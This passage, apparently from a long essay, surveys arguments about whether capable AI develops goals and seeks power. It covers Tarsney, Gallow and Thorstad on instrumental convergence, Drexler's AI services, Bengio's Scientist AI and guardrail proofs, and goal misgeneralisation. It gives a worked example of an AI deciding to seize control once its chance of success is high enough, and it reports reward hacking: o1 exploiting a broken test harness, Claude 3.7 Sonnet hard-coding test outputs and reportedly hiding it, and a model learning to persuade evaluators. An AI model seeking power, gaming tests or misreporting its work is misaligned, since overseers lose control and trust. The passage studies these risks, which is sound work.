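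A randomly drawn agent will therefore tend to choose the first option if most of the probability is on easy-to-please agents, and the second if most of it is on hard-to-please ones. Tarsney's three conditions allow both distributions, so any measure that ranked one option above the other would make the wrong prediction for one of them. For choices like this, knowing that an AI is instrumentally rational doesn't help us predict what it will do.

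### When near-absolute power is within reach

The problem largely disappears if an agent can get what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents would both want it, because no other position could give either of them more. A real agent is unlikely to have absolute power, but nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in what an agent can achieve make only small changes in its expected utility.

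Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence will predict more about future AI agents if their superhuman capabilities give them a good chance of near-absolute power. It may predict little in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals have no such chance, and where pursuing power is risky and often means giving up other desirable things, such as a quiet private life.

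This is the best formal support for a difference between AGI and ASI. An ASI might have a realistic chance of controlling everything, while an AI that only matched skilled humans seldom would, because it would have many rivals of similar ability.

Suppose an AI has the final goal of cataloguing every species of beetle. It assigns a utility of 0.6 to working peacefully for a museum, 1 to successfully seizing control of the world's laboratories, and 0 to trying and failing, since people would then switch it off. With a 5% chance of success, the attempt has an expected utility of 0.05, so the AI keeps working for the museum. If it becomes capable enough to have a 70% chance, the expected utility rises to 0.7 and it makes the attempt.

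The AI's behaviour would change abruptly when its chance of success passed 60%, although it would want only a complete catalogue of beetles both before and after. An observer could mistake this change for a tool beginning to have desires. A sudden change in behaviour at superhuman capability is therefore not enough to confirm the threshold reading, on which desires first appear at that level of capability.

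Tarsney most wants to know how often random agents would seek power when their chance of success is limited and failure would leave them worse off, but he leaves this to future research. The beetle example gives an answer for one very simple case. If we draw the value of peaceful work at random from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the proportion of agents that would attempt a takeover equals their chance of success, so 5% would try if they had a 5% chance, and 70% would try if they had a 70% chance.

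Superhuman capability might not be enough to give an AI such a chance. An ASI among many equally capable ASIs could be in much the same position as a person among people. But an AI of roughly human ability might have a good chance if a government had already put copies of it in charge of the country's army and power grid.

### How strong the biases are

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds much less convergence than Bostrom does, even though he grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence would have desires and that we should treat them as random. He first distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what the agent would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth.

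We can add a penalty of this kind to the choice between one outcome and many. Suppose the utilities are drawn from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and the agent loses 0.3 if it takes the branch with many outcomes.

| Outcomes on the second branch | Chance of taking it if it is free | Chance of taking it if it costs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 38% |
| 9 | 90% | 60% |
| 99 | 99% | 69% |

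The chance in the last column never goes above 70%, however many outcomes we add, because a perfect outcome is worth only 0.7 to the agent after the penalty. The single outcome on the first branch is better than that 30% of the time.

Gallow considers the reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources and technology at much lower cost than we can. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that its costs are low is already assuming something about its desires. He is right about costs such as breaking a promise or leaving a favourite task, but greater ability can reduce the risk of failure whatever the agent wants.

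In Gallow's own model, the agent can also care about how an outcome comes about. It may prefer to keep calculating π rather than take a break to rearrange humanity's atoms. He finds that in a single decision between two acts, random desires are exactly as likely to favour one as the other. With more acts, or a sequence of decisions, he finds three biases:

1. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In one of his examples with three acts, the probabilities are 38%, 33% and 29%.
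2. In many decisions it is more likely to keep its present desires than to change them. Suppose that if it keeps them it can choose between two prizes, and if it changes them it will certainly take the first. Keeping them gives it two possible results to choose from, against one if it changes them. If its preferences among the three results are independent and come from the same distribution, it will keep its desires two times out of three.
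3. It is more likely to make choices that allow further choices later. If it can take today's prize or wait to see tomorrow's, it will probably wait.

The third bias resembles self-preservation but can conflict with it. Gallow imagines a game in which an agent can either quit safely or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Because roulette leads to more choices, an agent with random desires may well be more likely to play than to quit. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources.

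He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". If someone asks him to pick a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people prefer round numbers, but he is very unlikely to pick either. Tarsney answers this sort of point by saying that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Tarsney is right about the stakes, but a probability of 50% would itself need an argument.

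Gallow and Tarsney reach different conclusions about survival partly because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney supposes that a living agent can get whatever a dead one would get by doing nothing. An agent in Gallow's model might care whether it is dead or merely inactive, and then these would be different outcomes, so a living agent could no longer get everything a dead one would. Tarsney acknowledges that an AI might dislike seeking power in itself, in which case no goal would be absolutely convergent. But he argues that if we know nothing about the AI's preferences, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power, so the weaker forms of convergence could still hold.

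Clark tries to avoid assuming that an AI's desires are random. He argues that people's ability to override an AI lowers its chance of achieving almost any goal it regards as settled, so it has some reason to make an override less likely. He concedes to Gallow that if we know the direction of a bias but not its size, we have "an incentive, not a prediction". The AI might make an override less likely by complying with people or making itself indispensable, without removing anyone's control by force. His argument also doesn't apply to an AI that is uncertain about its goal or expects people's corrections to improve its work.

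### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides the usual argument into three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would increase an agent's chance of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
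- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Many people pursue money, but few rob banks to get it, and almost nobody tries to control the world.

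The bank robbery shows that an agent may object to what it must do to get power, which the beetle example left out. The AI in that example cared only about beetles, so a higher chance of success was enough to change its mind. If it also cared about people, a successful takeover might be worth only 0.2 to it, in which case it would stay at the museum even if success were certain. Greater capability makes power easier to get, but the agent's final goals determine whether it accepts what it has to do to get it.

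Developers might also give an AI a badly specified goal by accident. Thorstad thinks language models are much less prone to exploit such mistakes, because they understand morality fairly well. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a language model can recognise why such a plan is wrong, but its answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what it would do as an agent.

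Thorstad makes three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. The first is that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which falls far short of disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense, but they give little argument for this. An agent could seek power in their sense to benefit humanity or save the whales.

His second objection is that if the theorem were a good guide to behaviour, developers could easily remove the danger. They could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland were large enough, the theorem would imply that most reward functions favour going there. But an intelligent agent seems more likely to notice that these states are all much the same and treat them like a single shutdown state.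 If so, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do. The k/(k + 1) example has the same problem, as the shades of grey paint showed.

The third objection is the most serious, because it applies to any argument about what "most" goals would favour. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped these values, he would prefer to rob her. If we added blackmail and murder to the list, most ways of rearranging his values would make him a criminal. This doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random, and training may not assign an AI's values at random either.

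Tarsney's paper came out a year before this version of Thorstad's and replies to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad. It answers some of these objections better than others. His framework covers survival, information and resources directly, so it doesn't have to start from shutdown. Inclusion and interiority also avoid the Dreamland problem, because they compare what an agent can achieve from two positions without counting states. In choices that fit those definitions, he derives Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization and shows that agents may accept real risks to gain power.

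His argument doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and he doesn't claim that it does. An agent can gain power in his sense without taking any from others. In his example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that any one of them could have whatever toppings they asked for, so each has absolute power over the pizza. One agent's power comes at another's expense when they want different things and won't give way, and he hasn't worked out when this would lead an AI to disempower people. He also gives no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be random or close to it, and he allows that these systems might predictably have values that make them uninterested in power. Thorstad's third objection therefore stands until we know what goals training produces.

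## AI services and Scientist AI: proposals for superintelligence without a single agent

If we can't be sure what goals training produces, we could try to build a superintelligence with no goals of its own, or with only small goals that end with each task. If that is possible, superhuman capability doesn't require a superhuman agent.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes four forms that an ASI might take. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world on its own to pursue broad, long-term aims. A tool is software that isn't an agent, like a route planner. A superintelligent system could in principle take any of these forms, though people who expect an ASI to want things are usually imagining a sovereign.

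### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) proposes that superintelligence could consist of "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of AI systems that each do a bounded task. A translation service, for example, receives a text, returns it in another language and stops. Together, the services could eventually do almost anything people want done, with each service doing its task better than any human.

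A superhuman translator might need to know a lot about psychology, history and chemistry. Drexler argues that if developers optimised it for both quality and efficiency, it would use all its computation to apply this knowledge to the text. He concludes that even superintelligent-level knowledge of the world need not lead to strategic behaviour.

Some of the services develop new services. Drexler reasons that if AI can gradually automate every human task, it can gradually automate AI research, which consists of human tasks. In his version, a development service builds and tests a separate product, and neither has to modify itself, whereas many accounts of self-improving AI describe one agent rewriting its own code. The translation service, for example, doesn't need to be able to design AI systems.

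Drexler also reverses the usual approach to advanced AI by starting with a behaviour and asking how engineers could produce it, rather than imagining a mind and asking how it will behave. On this view, intelligence is a property of performance and not a kind of mind. He observes that today's superhuman abilities belong to organisations. An aircraft manufacturer can design and build an airliner, which no individual could do, even though no single mind in the company understands the whole aircraft.

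### Who holds the goals when AI designs a drug

Drexler argues that AI could automate medical research without anyone having to define human welfare for it. Suppose a health ministry wants a new drug. The work might go like this:

| Step | What an AI service does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a disease | Estimates how many lives a new drug could save for each of several diseases | To work on malaria |
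| Finding a target | Ranks the malaria parasite's proteins by how likely the parasite is to die if a drug blocks them | Which protein to pursue |
| Designing molecules | Searches for molecules that bind to the protein | How much toxicity and cost to accept |
| Filling a gap | Builds and tests a service to predict effects in pregnancy, because none exists yet | How accurate it must be before anyone relies on it |
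| Planning trials | Proposes several trial designs, with the likely costs and risks of each | Which trial to run, if any |

The ministry holds the broad goal of reducing deaths from malaria, and each service has only a narrow target. The service that designs molecules has a desire in the thin sense that applied to AlphaZero, because it takes whatever steps it estimates will lead to a better molecule. But it evaluates only molecules, so it has no reason to stop the ministry from cancelling the project. A single agent with the final goal of ending malaria would have a reason to prevent the cancellation and to seek a larger budget.

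If we counted a complete set of superhuman services as one system, it would meet Morris and colleagues' definition of an ASI, even though none of the services had a goal beyond producing its next result.

Drexler emphasised specialised systems, but developers now often train one large model that can translate, write code and answer medical questions. That breadth need not be a serious problem for his proposal, because he allowed a service to have very broad knowledge as long as its task was bounded. A more serious problem is that companies also train these models to carry out long tasks by themselves.

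### An AI that only estimates probabilities

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning pioneer of deep learning, leads the team behind a proposal called Scientist AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that to escape human control, an AI needs intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goal-directedness. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and its only actions would be to give probabilities as answers.

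They use "goal-directedness" to mean a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that learns to label photographs as accurately as possible is not, since it doesn't favour any label. It would have a preference if its designers made it count one label twice as heavily as another.

The design has two components. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. It doesn't pick the best theory and ignore the others. It gives each theory a weight and averages their predictions:

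weight of a theory ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−L)

Here P(data | theory) is the probability of the data if the theory is true, and L is the length of the theory in bits. As in Legg and Hutter's measure, each extra bit halves the weight.

Suppose two theories explain the data on a new drug equally well. The simpler one gives a 1% chance of liver damage, and the other gives a 40% chance. The second theory is one bit longer, so it gets half the weight of the first. The weights are then 2/3 and 1/3, and the estimate is 2/3 × 1% + 1/3 × 40%, or 14%. A system that relied only on the simpler theory would have reported 1%, and doctors might have approved a dangerous drug.

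Computing this average over all possible theories is infeasible, so a neural network would have to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, which would make the system more accurate and safer. If they are right, the tendency reading, that systems become more goal-directed as they become more capable, would not hold for every way of building AI.

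The system would also have to learn from human writing without adopting the writers' goals. To do this, it would treat most text as evidence of what someone said. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that declares its product safe. Scientist AI would record that the company said this and separately estimate whether it is true.

### What has happened since 2025

Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that LawZero had $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. It planned to demonstrate the method first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models.

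*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail and gives a mathematical argument for its safety. The main component is now the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true.

1. Software converts documents and measurements into a fixed set of statements, and marks each as an observation or as something a person claimed.
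2. Training adjusts the Predictor to explain these statements. It never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this "consequence-invariant" training.
3. When someone asks a question, separate code decides whether to release the answer. This code includes a guardrail, which asks the Predictor how much the answer would increase the risk of a specified harm.

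The guardrail measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the harm happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If an answer would raise the probability from 1% to 2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.70, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

Bengio and colleagues then ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause more than an acceptable amount of harm despite the guardrail. They prove that, at any point in training:

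probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones that fit the data about equally well. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

They think R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor supervising a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

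But a neural network's errors often have a common cause. A Predictor that wrongly considered flattery harmless could misjudge thousands of flattering replies. The proof still holds, because it doesn't assume that errors are independent, but R might be much larger than the example suggests. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice. They suggest searching for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

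The 2026 paper is mostly theory. It gives requirements for the software that separates claims from observations but doesn't provide a finished algorithm, and it leaves experimental tests for later. On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help it train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI.

It is therefore unclear whether this approach could match the best current models, let alone outperform every human. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that most attempts to make AI safe by design depart significantly from the usual way of training the most advanced models. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried the relevant methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than the leading ones.

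### Whether agents would outcompete tools

Even if both proposals worked, people might prefer to build agents. The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2016) argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people who use Google Maps for directions really want to be at their destination without having to drive.

Human approval also takes time. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system needs for each decision, even infinitely fast software could only double the system's speed. Removing the person would remove that limit. People may also eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, teams increasingly won because the humans on the opposing team made mistakes.

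Drexler replies that speed matters most for tactical decisions, while strategic decisions depend more on quality. A system that could make an excellent strategic decision could instead suggest excellent options, and he expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority. The malaria drug example supports his view. If the project takes ten years, mainly because of clinical trials, and human approvals take four weeks in total, removing the approvals would save less than 1% of the time. An agent would have a far smaller advantage in this project than in trading.

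For many other jobs, the market has followed Gwern's prediction. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* describes heavy investment by OpenAI and Google in agents that could work as virtual employees. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio acknowledges that most leading laboratories are still pursuing autonomous agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between companies and countries favors more autonomous AI, and that only global coordination can prevent this. They hope coordination will be easier if a safer technology can provide many of the same benefits.

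Drexler doesn't deny that people will build agents either. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, an online forum post, quotes him as writing that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". He expects superintelligent services to come before superintelligent agents, and he thinks the services could help people defend themselves against dangerous agents. The services could also make such agents easier to build.

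### Whether thinking well requires acting

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system learns and reasons better if it can choose which parts of a document to concentrate on, how long to think, which examples to study and which experiments to run, all of which Gwern counts as actions. An agent can also do whatever a tool can do, by giving an answer and taking no further action, so with enough training it should never do worse.

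Some of these choices clearly don't require wider goals. AlphaZero, for example, chooses which continuations to examine without having any. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system could even choose experiments without being an agent. Suppose two theories about the malaria parasite predict the same result for one experiment and opposite results for another. The system can calculate from the probabilities alone that the second experiment would be more informative, and a scientist can decide whether to run it.

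Agency is harder to avoid if the system has to collect its own information. A program that orders laboratory supplies or pays people to answer surveys is acting in the world, even if it does so only to make better predictions. Gwern cites Bostrom's concern that an oracle could make its questions easier by simplifying the world it has to predict. Scientist AI would learn from a fixed dataset, so training would never reward it for changing the world. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that separate, auditable code would handle searches and tool use.

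This protection might reduce performance, because Scientist AI can't learn how to investigate the world by acting in it and receiving rewards for good results, which may be the best way to learn. Gwern's essay gives many examples in which choosing what to compute or study improves performance, but these examples don't show that superhuman performance needs rewards from the outside world.

A prediction can also be an action, because it can affect what happens. Suppose a trusted AI says that a bank will fail, so customers withdraw their money and the bank fails. If the AI had said that the bank would survive, the customers would have stayed and the bank would have survived. Either prediction would have been accurate, so a commitment to accuracy doesn't determine which one to give. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking what would happen if the AI had no effect on the world. In the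 2026 design, the code outside the Predictor chooses between such predictions by explicit criteria, such as a lower risk of harm. These criteria give the system a preference about outcomes, but people have written it down and can inspect it.

### Whether the parts could add up to an agent

A collection of services might behave like an agent even if no single service is one. Drexler answers that a system made of rational agents need not have a consistent set of preferences. For example, suppose three services vote on three molecules, A, B and C. If the first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, then a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the group has no consistent ranking.

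| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potency | A | B | C |
| Safety | B | C | A |
| Cost | C | A | B |

Two of the three services prefer molecule A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each service's preferences are consistent, but the majority's are circular, so we can't describe the group as trying to get the molecule it values most.

However, a system that goes in circles isn't much use to the ministry, whose engineers would probably add a coordinating service to combine the scores and choose a molecule. If the molecule failed, the coordinator might try another, then another protein, then a different laboratory, which would make it goal-directed. Drexler shows that a collection of services need not be an agent, but he doesn't show that useful collections will avoid becoming agents, and he says himself that the conditions for avoiding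 agent-like behaviour need further study. Much would depend on how broad the coordinator's task was and whether it had to ask people before changing the plan.

An oracle is even easier to turn into an agent. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues explain how someone could do this with Scientist AI:

1. Ask it what an agent would do next to achieve a particular goal.
2. Have another program carry out the answer.
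3. Give Scientist AI the results and ask again.

They propose using a second copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail that would block any question or answer whose estimated risk was too high. The guardrail would help only if the person running the loop kept it in place, so they also call for laws and international treaties. Their 2026 safety argument doesn't cover agents that people build on top of the Predictor.

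The system might even recommend such a loop. *Tools want to become agents*, another forum post, describes asking a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the available resources. The AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act as an agent. The AI could recommend this without wanting independence. Drexler argues that developers can optimise advice for quality without optimising it to make people accept it. The user could still reject the plan, but a busy user who trusts the AI might accept it.

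### Agency by design

The loop shows the difference between capability and agency more clearly than AlphaZero does. By itself, Scientist AI would answer questions about malaria. If a person added the loop, which is a short program, and gave it the goal of ending malaria, the same network with the same knowledge would become part of a system that pursues that goal.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar point in a passage that Gwern quotes. A tool and an agent can both calculate which action would best achieve some result, but the tool then displays the action, while the agent carries it out.

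If superintelligent systems turn out to be agents because people choose to build them that way, the threshold reading, on which desires first appear at superhuman capability, would be wrong to treat capability as the cause. It would also be wrong about the timing, because people can choose to build weaker systems as agents, and companies are already doing so.

Capability could still influence how much autonomy owners give an AI. As an AI improves, human checks add less to its results, so its owner gains more by removing them. More capable products would then have more autonomy. But a law that required human approval could break this pattern without making any system less capable, which wouldn't be possible if capability produced agency by itself.

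This explanation covers only the agency that people deliberately add. Training a system to get results may also give it goals that its developers didn't intend. And if Gwern is right that the most intelligent systems have to be agents, nobody will be able to build a superintelligence that isn't an agent. Even then, the agency would have to come first, because the system would need it to become superintelligent.

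## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: the argument that competence produces wants

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers who train an AI to succeed at hard tasks will give it wants, whether or not they mean to. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is mainly about superintelligence, but the argument in its third chapter, "Learning to Want", also applies to much weaker systems.

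### From hard tasks to wants

The argument has four steps:

1. Training rewards success. A language model first learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, developers then have it attempt tasks and adjust it according to how well it does. *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?*, one of the book's online supplements, explains that the model's outputs then stop being pure predictions, because they also steer towards a result.
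2. Hard tasks involve obstacles that nobody listed in advance. A system that gives up at the first one, or wanders off to do something else, fails and earns no reward.
3. Training therefore strengthens whatever keeps the system on course. In *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to include general mechanisms for keeping track of resources, spotting obstacles and getting round them, since a separate rule for each familiar problem would be no help with a new one.
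4. A system with these mechanisms behaves as if it wants the outcome.

The book illustrates the third step with two drivers. One memorises a list of turns, and the other learns the street map. Only the second can plan a route from a new starting point. Training drivers on enough different journeys would produce drivers of the second kind.

Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" to describe only behaviour. *Resources for Chapter 3* leaves open whether an AI would have anything like human feelings. Their example in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which had no passion for chess but behaved as though it wanted to win. Their usage is close to Dennett's intentional stance. In an earlier post, *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares gives the test that an AI wants an outcome if it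 brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. We wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out the oranges we gave it, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples.

One of the chapter's examples is o1, a model that OpenAI tested on hacking challenges in 2024. In one challenge, o1 had to break into a server and retrieve a secret text. A fault in the test had kept the server from starting, but o1 found an unprotected route to the software that ran the tests, started a new copy of the server and had it print the secret. A fixed script would have stopped at the error message. o1 was far from superintelligent, so this is good evidence that goal-directedness can appear at modest levels of capability, although the testers had set the goal in this case.

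Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar progression among machines and animals in *The Road to Wanting*. A thermostat keeps a house within a range of temperatures, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heating forever. Digger wasps are somewhat more flexible. A wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, goes in to inspect it, and comes out to fetch the cricket. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1915 that if he moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and that he could make her do this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp gave up the inspection after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. A beaver is probably more flexible still, since it can look for twigs of a different colour if the first ones it picks up are rotten.

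Each of these deals with more kinds of obstacle than the last, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a little planning must have been useful long before human intelligence evolved. Otherwise, mice would have kept brains the size of a spider's, which use less energy. On their account, wanting increases gradually from the thermostat upwards, with no special change when a system surpasses people. This is the tendency reading of the popular claim, and it conflicts with the threshold reading.

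### Pursuing a goal and having one

Soares writes that the connection between long tasks and wanting seems almost tautological to him. This is a strength of the argument, because if wanting an outcome and succeeding at long tasks both mean reaching an outcome despite obstacles, then a system that gets better at long tasks wants more by definition. But the argument is also weak because that definition leaves open whether the system will still want anything once the task is over.

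Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objects in the comments on Soares's post that if an AI wants something only in the sense that it finds good strategies for whatever its prompt asks for, we can change what it wants by changing the prompt. Suppose the travel assistant has been rerouting its user to Lisbon around strikes and cancellations. If she now asks for Porto, it will use the same skills to get her there, and it won't try to send her to Lisbon. Another commenter describes this as the difference between being able to pursue goals and having a goal.

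Soares, quoted by another commenter, answers that reality is too large and chaotic for anyone to plan everything in advance. A complete plan for a series of biological experiments would have to cover every possible combination of results, so in practice the planner has to stay involved. Christiano's supporters reply that we could ask an AI for the best next action after each result. This would resemble the loop around Scientist AI, in which a short program stores the goal and the network only answers questions. The whole system pursues the goal, but a person can replace the goal by editing a line of text.

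Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a very capable AI's goals would remain so easy to replace. They imagine an AI that saves merchants money by cutting a middleman out of a delivery network. The same skills would let it notice that its human overseers are slowing it down and find a way around them. The AI would have those skills, just as a locksmith has the skills of a burglar, but whether it uses them against its overseers depends on what it is trying to achieve and whether it objects to deceiving them.

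*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that an AI trained to be averse to doing what its operators would dislike wouldn't keep that aversion. The book compares this training to teaching an AI that the Earth is flat. As the AI gets smarter, the book argues, it will notice that the Earth is round and that going against its operators is often effective.

The comparison fails because, as Jebari and Lundborg argued, evidence can refute a belief but not a desire, and the same is true of an aversion. An AI could know that lying to its overseers would save the merchants money and still refuse to lie, just as Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. But the aversion could still fail, because training might have produced an aversion to something slightly different, such as lying in the kinds of situations that came up in training.

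### Goals that nobody intended

Soares also claims that the target an AI must pursue to do well at long tasks need not be the one its developers chose, though he says he gives even less argument for this. He compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and it did so by giving them desires for good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. The invention of birth control showed that people had never been aiming to have as many descendants as possible.

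*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this kind of mismatch in AI. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. The paper's best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward.

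In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach it reliably. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to go right, which had always led to the coin during training.

One might object that the agent had no goal at all and had just learned a habit. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test for this, which compares two explanations of the agent's path through a level, τ:

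p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R), with the sum taken over possible reward functions R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) × η_dev(d), with the sum taken over possible devices d

- A device is a program that follows some rule without optimising for anything.
- η is the probability we give each reward function or device before we see the path.
- p(τ | R) and p(τ | d) are the probabilities of the path if the system is pursuing R or is device d.

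The agent has misgeneralised its goal if its reward in the new levels is low but, on average, p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ). Suppose the agent can go left or right at ten places on a path, and it goes right at all ten, passing the coin. If the only device we consider is one that turns at random, p_dev(τ) is 1/1,024. Suppose we also consider two goals, which we treat as equally likely at first. An agent trying to reach the end would take this path with a probability of 0.9, and an agent trying to get the coin would take it with a probability of 0.01. Then p_agt(τ) is 0.455, which is greater than p_dev(τ), so the path looks goal-directed, and the probability that the goal was to reach the end is about 99%.

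The test depends heavily on which devices we include. A device that always goes right would explain the path better than either goal. Langosco and colleagues say the calculation is intractable in practice, though they carried it out for a small grid world.

Later work confirms the basic result. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in this way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin, and the small difference could have come from getting stuck less often or avoiding monsters and lava.

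The CoinRun agent could play only one simple game, so an AI doesn't need to be superhuman, or even general, to pursue a goal nobody intended. We also shouldn't call this goal self-given, because the agent never decided that it preferred the wall to the coin. Training had never given it a reason to distinguish between them.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the agent appears to have pursued keys as an end in themselves, though for its designers they were only an instrumental goal. The agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

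Goal misgeneralisation differs from setting the wrong goal, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls goal misspecification. The report cites an experiment in which feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was correct, but no better at being correct. *Aren't AIs just tools?* describes a similar problem with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2025 model. When asked to write a program that passed certain tests, it sometimes wrote one that returned the values the tests expected without solving the problem. Some users reported that it also hid this from them. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was correct, so checking it more carefully would not have revealed the problem.

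More varied training did help. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Rohin Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent then went to the coin wherever it was in the test levels. This is a reason to doubt Soares's view that an AI is very unlikely to acquire exactly the goal its programmers intended, at least for simple goals. But developers of a general AI have to think of the relevant variation in advance, and they can't easily give an AI in training a real opportunity to take control of a power grid.

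Greater capability doesn't remove this ambiguity by itself. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) discusses a proof by Richens and Everitt that an agent robustly capable in an environment must have learned how causes and effects work there. The proof takes the agent's goal as given, so a more capable CoinRun agent would need a more accurate picture of the game but could still be trying to reach the wall. The paper also proves that training in an environment that doesn't distinguish two goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation.

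Researchers still know little about which goal a system will end up with in such cases. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for patterns by training agents in more than 100 ways and testing each in over 250 unfamiliar environments. If developers could predict a system's goals from its training, they could avoid unintended ones much more easily.

### Three dollars a cycle

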